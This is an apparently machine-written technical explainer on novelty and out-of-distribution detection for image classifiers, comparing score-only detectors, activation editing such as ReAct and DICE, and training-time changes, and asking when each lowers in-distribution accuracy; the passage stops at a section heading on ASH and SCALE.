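# Post-hoc and built-in novelty detection: when changing a classifier's internals lowers its accuracy

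## What is novelty rejection, and where can a detector enter a classifier?

A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. With novelty rejection, the system withholds its answer when an input appears to belong to none of them. To identify such inputs, a novelty detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Inputs on the wrong side of the threshold go to a fallback, often a human expert.

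*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the reject option to work from 1970 and distinguishes two reasons for using it. Ambiguity rejection is for familiar kinds of input that are hard to label because the known classes overlap or the model fits them badly. Novelty rejection is for inputs too unlike anything in the training data.

Some novelty detectors only read values from a trained classifier. Others edit its internal values as it runs or change how it is trained, and either change can make the classifier worse at its original task.

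### Why softmax always names a known class

Mosquito control programmes need to know which species their traps hold, since only a few carry disease. Goodwin, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2021), in *Mosquito species identification using convolutional neural networks with a multitiered ensemble model*, trained an image classifier on 16 of the more than 3,500 described mosquito species, using mostly damaged, wild-caught specimens. Eventually a trap will hold a species outside those 16, and a plain classifier can only label it as one of the 16.

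Bigger training sets do not remove the problem. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) points out that SpeciesNet, a wildlife system trained on more than 60 million images of about 2,000 species, still cannot identify species outside its training data. Unknown species can also look like known ones. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies insects whose wing shapes, textures and colours match those of a known species, which makes a confident wrong answer likely.

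The cause lies in the last step of the computation. Write x for the input, here a photograph. Most of the network turns x into a vector of activations h(x), the penultimate features. The last layer is linear: it multiplies these features by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b,

z = W h(x) + b.

The vector z holds one number per class, its logit. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, argmax z. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

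p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Softmax converts logits of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Subtracting 10 from each logit makes all three low but doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The probabilities of the known classes always sum to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y for a training image whose true class is y, averaged over the training set. Lowering it pushes the true class's logit up relative to the others. Every training image has one of the known labels, so the loss places no direct constraint on the classifier's output for other kinds of input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten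 digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

Softmax can still be useful for novelty rejection despite that figure, because real digits mostly received an even higher top probability than the noise did. Ranking inputs by top probability therefore helps separate known from novel ones, even when the probabilities themselves are misleading. A detector computes a novelty score S(x) and accepts the input if S(x) is at or above a threshold τ. From here on, a high score means the input looks known, though some papers flip the sign. The simplest score is the top softmax probability. *A Swin Transformer-based model for mosquito species identification* sets the threshold at the lowest confidence among correctly identified images, and its system reports only the genus for images below that threshold.

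### Known inputs, novel inputs, and three names for one problem

An input is in-distribution (ID), or known, if it belongs to one of the training classes, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or novel, if it belongs to none of them. A change in appearance doesn't make an input novel. A mosquito that has lost its scales in the trap is still a known input if its species was in the training set. A blurred photograph of a dog is also a known input for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, so a detector that rejects it makes a mistake. Researchers call such a change in appearance covariate shift, and they call the arrival of a new class semantic shift.

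Near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, are generally harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, applies this distinction to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. It counts photographs of other objects, such as apples or bottles, as near, and handwritten digits, textures and scenery as far. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found it hard to draw the line by meaning for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so they drew it by how well existing detectors performed on each dataset. The "near" label for ImageNet therefore partly reflects how hard a dataset is for current detectors.

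Research on this problem goes under several names. According to Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, novelty detection in the strict sense has a single known class. Open-set recognition trains on some classes of a dataset and tests on all of them, while OOD detection usually takes its novel inputs from a different dataset. The aim is nearly the same, and methods carry over. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from both fields on both kinds of benchmark and found that those that did well on one tended to do well on the other. The test protocol still matters when comparing results, because held-out classes from the same dataset share its cameras and style, which makes for near-OOD tests, whereas inputs from a different dataset may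 be detectable from their look alone.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores ten inputs, six known and four novel, with these invented results:

| Score S(x) | Input | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | known | right |
| 0.95 | known | right |
| 0.91 | known | right |
| 0.84 | known | right |
| 0.80 | novel | wrong by necessity |
| 0.77 | known | right |
| 0.60 | novel | wrong by necessity |
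| 0.55 | known | wrong |
| 0.40 | novel | wrong by necessity |
| 0.30 | novel | wrong by necessity |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random novel one, with ties counted as half. It doesn't require choosing a threshold. The table's six known and four novel inputs form 24 pairs. The novel input at 0.80 scores below four known inputs, the one at 0.60 below five, and the last two below all six. So 21 of the 24 pairs are ordered correctly, an AUROC of 87.5%. Random scoring would give 50% on average.

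FPR95 instead fixes the threshold τ so that the detector accepts 95% of known inputs, then measures the share of novel inputs that the detector wrongly accepts. This report uses the definition in *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023). With only six known inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so τ = 0.55. Two of the four novel inputs also pass, so FPR95 is 50%.

Papers differ, however, on which class is the "positive" one in "false positive rate". Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat known inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat novel inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of known inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. In the table,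 catching all four novel inputs requires a threshold above 0.80, which also rejects two of the six known inputs, so the same detector has an FPR95 of 33% under this convention. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in use, and some papers that don't specify one. AUROC is the same under either convention, because swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves every pair in the same order.

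An operator can set a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs using only the known inputs they already have, but setting one that catches 95% of novel inputs requires a sample of novel inputs, which nobody has collected yet.

A threshold set on known images can work well for one kind of novel input and poorly for another. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set a threshold for a CIFAR-10 classifier so that it rejected 5% of known images. At that threshold, it wrongly accepted 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, and 50.9% of a set of photographed house numbers, despite an AUROC of 89.9% on the house numbers.

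### Three places for a detector

A score-only detector computes a score S(x) from the trained network's logits, penultimate features or some other internal quantity, without changing the network.

Activation editing clips, prunes or rescales entries of h(x) while the network runs, before they reach the last layer. It does not change the trained weights. The detector computes its score from the logits that the edited features produce. The edits are meant to widen the gap between the scores of known and novel inputs.

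The earliest point at which a detector can enter is through a training-time change, which is any change to the loss, layers, output head or training data made to help detect novelty. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, fine-tune the classifier on extra images from outside its classes, with an added loss term that pushes the softmax output on those images towards equal probabilities. The resulting weights differ from those of ordinary training.

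This division follows *Scaling for Training Time and Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Many papers use a coarser one, in which "post-hoc" covers everything that works on an already trained network, including both score-only detectors and activation editing. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) groups them this way, but puts the two in separate subcategories.

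People often call any change to a network's internals "architectural", including clipped activations and new loss functions. Strictly, an architectural change adds or replaces layers or output heads. Tan and colleagues make one when they give each known species a second output, an "exit" logit that training raises for similar-looking unknown species. Fine-tuning on extra images leaves the architecture unchanged but can change any of the network's predictions. Knowing whether a method is architectural in the strict sense is therefore not enough to tell whether it affects accuracy.

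A detector can also be outside the network, as an independent model that filters inputs before the classifier receives them. Hendrickx and colleagues call this a separated rejector. It works with any classifier, including one whose internals are inaccessible, but it cannot use anything the classifier has learned.

### The label path and the score path

A classifier with a detector has two outputs, a predicted class and a score S(x). The label path is the computation that produces the predicted class, from x through h(x) and z to argmax z. The score path is the computation that produces S(x). The two paths may share almost every layer. Accuracy depends only on the label path, so a detector can lower accuracy only by changing something on that path.

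ODIN, a detector from Liang and colleagues, is an early, clear example of novelty detection that leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. It makes a small change to each image that raises the top softmax probability, usually more for known images than for novel ones. The network produces the score from the altered image, which takes an extra pass, and the label from the original.

Results on insects show the same separation between accuracy and novelty detection. Tan and colleagues compare six post-hoc detectors that share one trained classifier. All six have an accuracy of 93.7%, but their AUROC against unknown species from the same region ranges from 79.5% to 92.7%. The methods that do not share that classifier have accuracies between 91.5% and 95.2%, so a different label path can evidently give higher or lower accuracy.

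Whether activation editing can change a classifier's answer depends on which features the system uses for the label. If the system takes argmax from the edited logits, the edit can change the answer. If it computes the last layer twice, with edited features for the score and the original features for the label, the answer cannot change. Two published statements that seem to conflict can therefore both be right. Krumpl and colleagues write that post-hoc methods, in which they include activation editing, preserve performance on known inputs. Xu and colleagues write that several editing methods reduce accuracy because they alter inference.

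### ID accuracy and coverage

ID accuracy is the share of test inputs from known classes that the classifier labels correctly, measured before the detector rejects any. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the detector accepts for classification. Moving the detector's threshold changes coverage but not ID accuracy.

In the table above, the classifier labels five of six known inputs correctly, an ID accuracy of 83%. With τ = 0.55, the detector accepts eight of ten inputs, a coverage of 80%. Raising τ to 0.82 lowers coverage to 40%, but the classifier labels all four accepted inputs correctly, so its accuracy on accepted inputs is 100%. Any detector that ranks inputs sensibly can raise that figure by rejecting more inputs, which is why Hendrickx and colleagues insist on weighing it against coverage.

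In the mosquito system, the same network with the same weights names the species with or without the novelty detector, but the two reported accuracies measure different things. Goodwin and colleagues report 97.0% for their 16-species classifier alone and 89.1% for the classifier behind the detector. The second figure counts all unknown species as one additional class and treats every rejected known specimen as an error. The detector accepted only about 81% of known specimens, and the published averages together imply that roughly 78% to 81% of known specimens received their correct species name.

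That is a real loss of coverage for a control programme, which must now send a fifth of its familiar mosquitoes to an expert. The operator can recover some of that coverage by loosening the detector, though this means accepting more unknown species. Adjusting the threshold would not repair damage to the label path, because it cannot correct a wrong argmax.

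## Why does a detector that only reads the network leave accuracy unchanged?

A trained classifier assigns an input x to the class c(x) = argmax_k z_k. ID accuracy depends only on c(x) and the true classes of the known test inputs. A score-only detector adds a separate function, S(x), without changing any weight, layer or preprocessing step used to compute c(x). ID accuracy on any test set therefore stays exactly the same, whatever the score or threshold.

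A score-only detector cannot change the class the network predicts for any input, so showing that accuracy is unchanged requires no experiment. If the measured accuracy changes when an engineer adds such a detector, the code has a bug. The score may use the predicted class, as some of the scores below do, but it must not affect the label. The detector will still reject some known inputs, which reduces coverage.

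### Scores that need only the logits

The maximum softmax probability of Hendrycks and Gimpel, S(x) = max_k p_k, uses numbers that the classifier computes anyway, but it can make a familiar input look novel when several classes resemble each other. Suppose a photograph of a dog fits two breeds equally well and gets logits of 9, 9 and 0. Softmax splits the probability between the two breeds, so the top probability is only 50%. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposes the maximum logit instead, S(x) = max_k z_k, which is 9 here and would still be 9 if more breeds fit equally well.

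Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine all the logits into an energy score:

S(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k).

They define energy as the negative of this quantity, so known inputs have low energy and a high score. The link to softmax is exact:

log max_k p_k = max_k z_k − log Σ_k exp(z_k).

The top probability therefore depends only on the gap between the maximum logit and the energy score. Both tend to be high for known inputs, and the subtraction cancels their common level. Three invented inputs show the effect, with a threshold of 3 on the energy score:

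| Logits | Predicted class | Top probability | Maximum logit | Energy score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | first | 0.936 | 4 | 4.07 | accept |
| 1.5, 1.2, 1.0 | first | 0.426 | 1.5 | 2.35 | reject |
| −6, −9, −10 | first | 0.936 | −6 | −5.93 | reject |

The detector withholds the answer in the second and third rows but doesn't change any label. The first class has the largest logit in every row, with or without a detector. The third row's logits are the first row's logits minus 10, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy score by 10.

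Liu and colleagues found a real pair like this on a CIFAR-10 network, which gave a photograph from a known class a top probability of 1.00 and a photographed house number 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six novel datasets, switching from top probability to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose by only one point, to 91.9%, and fell on house numbers and textures, so much of the benefit depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

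Liu and colleagues attribute the higher scores of known inputs to the training loss, which pushes up the true class's logit, the term that dominates the sum. The loss tends to have this effect but doesn't guarantee it, because cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits. A network could add any amount to all of an image's logits, which would change its energy score but not its loss. The score works much better on some networks than on others. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it on two ImageNet classifiers with eight novel datasets. Its average AUROC was 87.1% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 70.8% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

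### Scores that use the features

The last layer discards information. A typical CIFAR-10 network turns 512 penultimate features, h(x), into ten logits, and many different feature vectors yield the same logits. A score computed from h(x) can therefore separate inputs that have the same logits.

The Mahalanobis score, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class. It requires one pass over the labelled training set to compute the mean feature vector μ_k of each class and a covariance matrix C that all classes share. Then

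MD_k(x) = (h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k), and S(x) = −min_k MD_k(x).

The matrix C⁻¹ scales distance relative to the usual spread of the training features, so a small departure in a direction where those features hardly vary adds a lot to the distance.

Lee and colleagues justify the score by showing that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the form of a linear layer followed by softmax. But a network with a softmax layer need not have Gaussian features. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the lengths of feature vectors vary so strongly in many networks that the Gaussian assumption fails badly. Dividing each vector by its length before computing the distance improved detection consistently across 44 models. The divided vectors are used only to compute the score, and the last layer still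 receives the original h(x).

Lee and colleagues also tried using the distances to assign the label, giving each input the class with the nearest mean. This classifier roughly matched the accuracy of softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and house numbers. The invariance argument no longer applies here, because the label comes from the nearest mean instead of softmax. The match in accuracy was measured on these three datasets and may not hold on others.

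Plain Mahalanobis distance does poorly on near-OOD inputs, and Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, worked out why. The distance is a sum of contributions from independent directions in feature space. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the novel ones, the novel images stood out in the 120 directions where training features vary most. In all the others they looked like known images, and those directions added enough to the sum to drown the difference. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term:

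S(x) = −min_k (MD_k(x) − MD_0(x)),

where MD_0 is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features with their labels ignored. In directions that don't distinguish the classes, the two terms nearly cancel. AUROC rose from 74.9% to 81.0%, slightly above the 80.1% of the maximum softmax probability. The correction does not always help. On a large pretrained vision transformer that Ren and colleagues fine-tuned for CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94.4% and the relative one 93.1%.

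*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the Gaussian assumption. The detector stores the features of the training images, each scaled to length one. It scales h(x) the same way and finds the distance d_k(x) to the k-th nearest stored vector. The score is S(x) = −d_k(x). This works for classes of any shape in feature space, but it requires keeping and searching the stored vectors.

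*ViM* (2022), short for virtual-logit matching, uses features and logits together. Training features vary mainly within a limited set of directions, their principal subspace. After a shift of origin that absorbs the bias b, the detector takes r(x), the part of the feature vector that lies outside this subspace, and turns its length into one extra "virtual" logit, α‖r(x)‖. The constant α puts this logit on the same scale as the others. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) writes it as the average maximum logit of known inputs divided by their average ‖r(x)‖. The softmax probability of the virtual class is then

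exp(α‖r(x)‖) / (Σ_k exp(z_k) + exp(α‖r(x)‖)),

and a high value means novel. Ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them, in reverse, by

S(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − α‖r(x)‖,

which is the energy score minus a penalty for features that fit no training pattern. An input with logits 4, 1 and 0 passes the energy threshold of 3. If its virtual logit is 5, the virtual class gets a probability of 72%, and ViM can reject it. The predicted class still comes from the three original logits.

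### ODIN changes the image, but only for the score

ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues that scores an altered image but labels the original, computes

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_c(x; T)), and S(x) = max_k p_k(x̃; T),

where p_k(x; T) is the softmax probability after dividing all logits by a temperature T, and c is the predicted class. The gradient ∇_x gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel so as to raise the probability of c. For one CIFAR-10 network, Liang and colleagues used T = 1000 and ε = 0.0012.

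Dividing all logits by the same positive temperature keeps their order, so the temperature could not change a label even if the system used it for classification. The nudge to the image could change the label, because a fixed-size step meant to strengthen the predicted class can overshoot into another class. The label must therefore come from the original image, so ODIN leaves the network's test error on CIFAR-10 at 4.81% while lowering FPR95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet images from 34.7% to 4.3%.

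Bad tuning can ruin a detector's score but can't change ID accuracy, so the detection figures are less reliable than the accuracy. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε for each novel dataset using 1,000 images from that same dataset, which an operator won't have. The OpenOOD benchmark of Zhang and colleagues instead tunes detectors on novel images whose classes don't appear in the test. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) compile results under this protocol in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. In those results, ODIN has an AUROC of 88.0% on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, below the 90.7% of the plain softmax probability.

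### OpenMax, the borderline case

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016), Bendale and Boult fitted OpenMax to a ready-made ImageNet classifier. Like the scores above, OpenMax needs no retraining, but it replaces softmax with a new calculation that produces both the label and the novelty decision, so it can change which label the classifier gives.

OpenMax first averages the logit vectors of the correctly classified training images in each class. For each class, it then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances between those images and their class average. For a new input, the fitted distributions give the probability that the input is an outlier for each of the top few classes. OpenMax removes a share of each of these classes' logits, based on that probability and weighted most heavily for the top-ranked class, and adds the total removed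 to a new "unknown" logit. Softmax over the revised logits gives the final probabilities. The system rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Because the reductions differ from class to class, they can change which known class comes first. Take invented logits of 4.0 for class A, 3.5 for class B and 0 for class C. Suppose the input lies far from the average of A, so that A loses 40% of its logit, and close to the average of B, which loses 5%:

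| Class | Original logit | Softmax | Revised logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.62 | 2.40 | 0.24 |
| B | 3.5 | 0.37 | 3.33 | 0.61 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| unknown | none | none | 1.78 | 0.13 |

The label changes from A to B, and with a rejection threshold of 0.5 the system accepts the input. OpenMax has therefore introduced an error if the true class was A, or corrected one if it was B. ViM also adds an extra class to the softmax, but it doesn't change the original logits, so the probabilities of all known classes shrink by the same factor and keep their order.

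Bendale and Boult state that OpenMax often ranks the classes differently from softmax. One of their ImageNet photographs is labeled agama, a kind of lizard, but also shows a jeep. OpenMax rejected the match to agama and ranked jeep first, with a probability of 0.26.

"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" describes OpenMax's effect on correct classification as a "modest impact". Its main comparison computes a single F-measure over 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 images of unknown classes and 15,000 synthetic images designed to fool the network. This measure counts wrong labels and wrong acceptances together, so it does not isolate the effect on correct classification. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these images correctly than softmax with a threshold did, but that improvement could hide a loss on the known classes. An operator who wants OpenMax's novelty estimate without this risk can use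 the probability of "unknown" as S(x) and take the label from the original logits, so that the invariance argument applies again.

### The score can use only what the features kept

If a known input and a novel one have the same features, h(x) = h(x′), the network has discarded the difference between them. Every score computed from h is then the same for both, so a score-only detector cannot separate them at any threshold. The same holds for the logits and for any earlier layer.

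Training a classifier does little to preserve the information that novelty detection needs. Suppose leg colour never helps to distinguish the species in a mosquito classifier's training set. Cross-entropy then does not reward the network for representing leg colour, even if it is the only visible feature that identifies a new species in next year's traps. In the extreme case, called feature collapse, the network maps novel inputs to the same features as known ones. Preventing this is a main reason for constraining the latent space during training.

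The benchmark figures are consistent with this. The table gives AUROC for one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, under the OpenOOD protocol. The maximum logit and energy rows are averages of the per-dataset results from Karmacharya and colleagues, and the other rows come from Yahiaoui and colleagues. All eight detectors use the same frozen network, so its ID accuracy is the same for each.

| Score | Reads | Needs from the training set | Far-OOD | Near-OOD |
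|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | logits | nothing | 85.2% | 76.0% |
| Maximum logit | logits | nothing | 89.6% | 76.5% |
| Energy | logits | nothing | 89.5% | 75.9% |
| ODIN | logits, input gradient | nothing | 89.5% | 74.8% |
| Mahalanobis | features | class means, covariance | 74.3% | 55.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | features | the same, plus overall mean and covariance | 86.4% | 77.0% |
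| k-nearest neighbour | features | stored features | 90.2% | 71.1% |
| ViM | features, logits | principal subspace, α | 92.7% | 72.1% |

Every score does worse on near-OOD inputs, where none exceeds 77.0%. ViM, the best on far-OOD inputs, scores four points below the plain softmax probability on near-OOD ones.

A low AUROC doesn't prove that the information is missing from the features. The two Mahalanobis scores use the same features, yet their AUROCs on near-OOD inputs differ by more than 21 points. Some of the shortfall comes from poor formulas, but the table doesn't show how much.

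### Reading several layers

If later layers discard information, a detector can look for it in earlier ones, still without changing the network. Lee and colleagues added up Mahalanobis scores from many layers in 2018. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and house numbers as the novel ones, this reduced the share of novel images wrongly accepted from 45.5% to 8.6%. The improvement did not hold up in the OpenOOD figures for CIFAR-10, where the multi-layer version has a far-OOD AUROC of 73.9%, against 89.7% for the single-layer version.

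Newer detectors combine layers more successfully. Yahiaoui and colleagues monitor the penultimate features and, for selected convolutional layers, each channel's minimum, maximum and share of active positions. They divide each class's training images into clusters and record the range of each quantity within each cluster. The ranges for each cluster form a box. For a new input, the simplest version counts how many quantities fall outside the best-fitting box of the predicted class. A refined version averages this count over all classes, weighted by their softmax probabilities. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, it reaches 95.1% on far-OOD inputs and 78.6% on near-OOD inputs, better than every row of the table on both.

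In their CIFAR-100 experiments, the detector scored 83.5% on far-OOD inputs and 79.6% on near-OOD ones using penultimate features alone. Adding the last three convolutional layers of each block raised the far-OOD score to 90.0% but lowered the near-OOD score to 77.1%. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that early layers represent edges, colours and textures, which near-OOD images share with the known ones, so these layers add mostly noise to the comparison for near-OOD inputs. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known ones, the detector got its best near-OOD results from the output of the last block alone, scoring 82.3% on ViT-B/16 and 83.0% on Swin-T, another vision transformer.

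*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) averages the features of each known class at several layers to form one prototype per class and layer. It scores an input by taking its cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two vectors, to the best-matching prototype at each layer and averaging over the layers. A labelled sample of 5% to 10% of the training data is enough to build good prototypes. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over five novel datasets was 95.0%, against 90.8% for the maximum softmax probability. When the novel images came from CIFAR-100, it was 87.9%, slightly below the softmax score's 88.8%.

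On ImageNet, Prototype Fusion reached an AUROC of 87.0% and an FPR95 of 43.0% with a ResNet-50. Its large margins over older methods there deserve little weight, because results for one of those methods, the energy score, differ widely between papers. Gul and colleagues report an AUROC of 51.3%, close to chance, for the energy score on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs. Karmacharya and colleagues measured 90.6% with the same architecture and a novel dataset also called iNaturalist.

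Karmacharya and colleagues freeze the classifier and train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of each selected layer. This small auxiliary network converts an activation vector into a code with a limited number of active entries, then reconstructs the vector from that code. The score is the cosine similarity between the input's code and the average code of its predicted class, again averaged over layers. The detector uses the classifier's prediction but does not change it, so ID accuracy stays the same.

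The autoencoder detector averaged 92.4% AUROC over the eight novel datasets on ViT-B/16, three points above the best older method in the comparison, with an FPR95 of 26.4%. On ResNet-50 it led ViM by only 0.3 points of AUROC (89.6% against 89.3%), and ViM had the lower FPR95 (29.3% against 30.5%). The average also makes the method look better than it is, because the eight datasets include handwritten digits, clothing and medical images, which look nothing like ImageNet. SSB-hard, a near-OOD set built from further ImageNet-style categories, is a harder test. On that set the detector scored 72.6% with ViT-B/16, level with relative Mahalanobis distance, which needs only the final features, and 64.3% with ResNet-50, well below the maximum logit's 72.5%.

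Karmacharya and colleagues also tested ImageNet photographs with added corruptions such as blur, and counted them as novel. These images largely overlapped with clean ones in the transformer's final layer, but were clearly separate in layers 4 and 7. The overlap is mostly welcome in a detector of unknown classes, because the corrupted images still show known classes and the classifier may well label them correctly. A detector that reads the earlier layers is more likely to reject them, which would leave ID accuracy unchanged but reduce coverage of inputs the network had learned to handle.

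## What happens to accuracy when activations are edited at inference?

Activation editing replaces the penultimate features h(x) with edited ones, h′(x), before the last layer computes

z′ = W h′(x) + b.

The detector computes its score, usually the energy score, from z′. Unless otherwise noted, the accuracy figures below are for systems that also predict the label from z′.

### ReAct clips the largest features

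In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) recorded the penultimate-layer activations of an ImageNet ResNet-50 for known images and for plant photographs from iNaturalist. The average activation was nearly the same in every unit for known images, but it varied widely for the plants, with some units far above the rest. These high activations feed directly into the logits and can give a novel image a high energy score.

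ReAct caps each feature at a constant c:

h′_i = min(h_i, c).

The engineer uses known inputs to set the cap, c. Clipping at the 90th percentile means that 90% of the activations on those inputs lie below c. The cap changes a known input's activations little, because most of them are moderate, but it lowers the spikes in a novel input's activations to c.

Sun and colleagues worked out how much the cap removes on average. If a feature follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, cut off at zero, the expected reduction is

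E[h_i − h′_i] = σ φ(t) − (c − μ)(1 − Φ(t)), with t = (c − μ)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 raises the expected reduction from 0.04 to 0.20. Novel inputs have the larger spread, so they lose more, and their long right tail adds to the loss. Their logits then tend to fall further than those of known inputs, and so does their energy score.

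Batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales each unit using its mean and variance over the training data, seems to be part of the cause of the spikes. Those statistics don't fit novel images. When Sun and colleagues recomputed them on a batch of novel images, the spikes disappeared, and AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 90.0% to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct. An operator can't use this method, because it requires knowing in advance which inputs are novel. Batch normalization can't be the whole cause, because a network with weight normalization, which doesn't use such statistics, showed similar spikes. ReAct lowered that network's FPR95 from 50.3% to 26.8%.

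The table gives results for the ImageNet ResNet-50 at different caps. FPR95 and AUROC are averages over four novel datasets: iNaturalist, two sets of scenes (SUN and Places) and Textures.

| Percentile | Cap c | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping | none | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
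| 90th | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 85th | 0.84 | 34.08% | 92.05% | 72.91% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |
| 10th | 0.06 | 74.70% | 57.55% | 1.22% |

Clipping achieves most of its reduction in FPR95 with little loss of accuracy. Clipping activations at the 95th percentile lowers FPR95 by 23 points and accuracy by a third of a point. Clipping at the 90th lowers FPR95 by another four points and accuracy by another full point. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile based on FPR95 on images of random noise, a criterion that ignores accuracy. Clipping at still lower percentiles worsens both FPR95 and accuracy. At the 10th percentile, the cap reduces most features to the same small value, and the classifier gets almost everything wrong.

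Published figures for how much accuracy ReAct loses differ. The table above implies a loss of 1.33 points at the 90th percentile. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) reports a drop from 76.13% to 73.75%, or 2.38 points. Both papers give the same edited accuracy to two decimals but different baselines, so the larger loss probably comes from comparing an old edited result with a new baseline. Xu and colleagues report a drop of only 0.60 points, from 76.18% to 75.58%, under the OpenOOD protocol, where tuning may have led to a higher cap. The safest estimate for the 90th percentile is 1.33 points, because both accuracies used to calculate it come from the same table.

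All of these are net losses. The small gain at the 99th percentile shows that clipping also corrects some wrong labels, so more images must change label than the fall in accuracy implies.

### DICE hides some features from some classes

To compute a class's logit, a classifier multiplies each feature's activation by a weight and adds the results. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, found that for known inputs, a small subset of features contributes most of a class's logit. Novel inputs also activate many of the other features, which adds noise to the sum. DICE (directed sparsification) drops the weights that contribute this noise.

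It first estimates the average contribution of feature i to class k over the training data:

V_ki = average of W_ki h_i(x).

A mask M then keeps the weights with the largest entries in V and sets the others to zero:

z′ = (M ⊙ W) h(x) + b,

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Strictly, DICE edits weights and leaves the activations alone, but the effect is the same as hiding certain features from certain classes. The mask applies only at inference, and the trained weights remain available.

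If the contributions are independent, dropping a term reduces the logit's variance by that term's variance. The dropped terms are noisy for novel inputs, so removing them makes those inputs' scores vary less. This doesn't guarantee a better detector, because the variance also falls for known inputs and the two groups' average scores could move closer together. In Sun and Li's test on a CIFAR-100 network, the average gap between the maximum logits of known and novel inputs widened slightly as the spread shrank, from 6.67 without masking to between 7.28 and 8.04 at the sparsity levels they tried.

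On the ImageNet ResNet-50, with the four novel datasets used for ReAct, DICE lowered FPR95 from 58.4% to 34.8% by dropping 70% of the last layer's weights. Dropping the same share at random instead raised FPR95 to 76.3%, and dropping the weights of smallest magnitude lowered it only to 52.8%. Combining DICE with ReAct lowered FPR95 to 27.3%.

DICE masks different weights for each class, so the logits change by different amounts and their order can change. Djurisic and colleagues found that DICE had lower ImageNet accuracy than the unmodified network when they also used the masked layer to predict the label.

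### ASH, SCALE and the dispute over pruning

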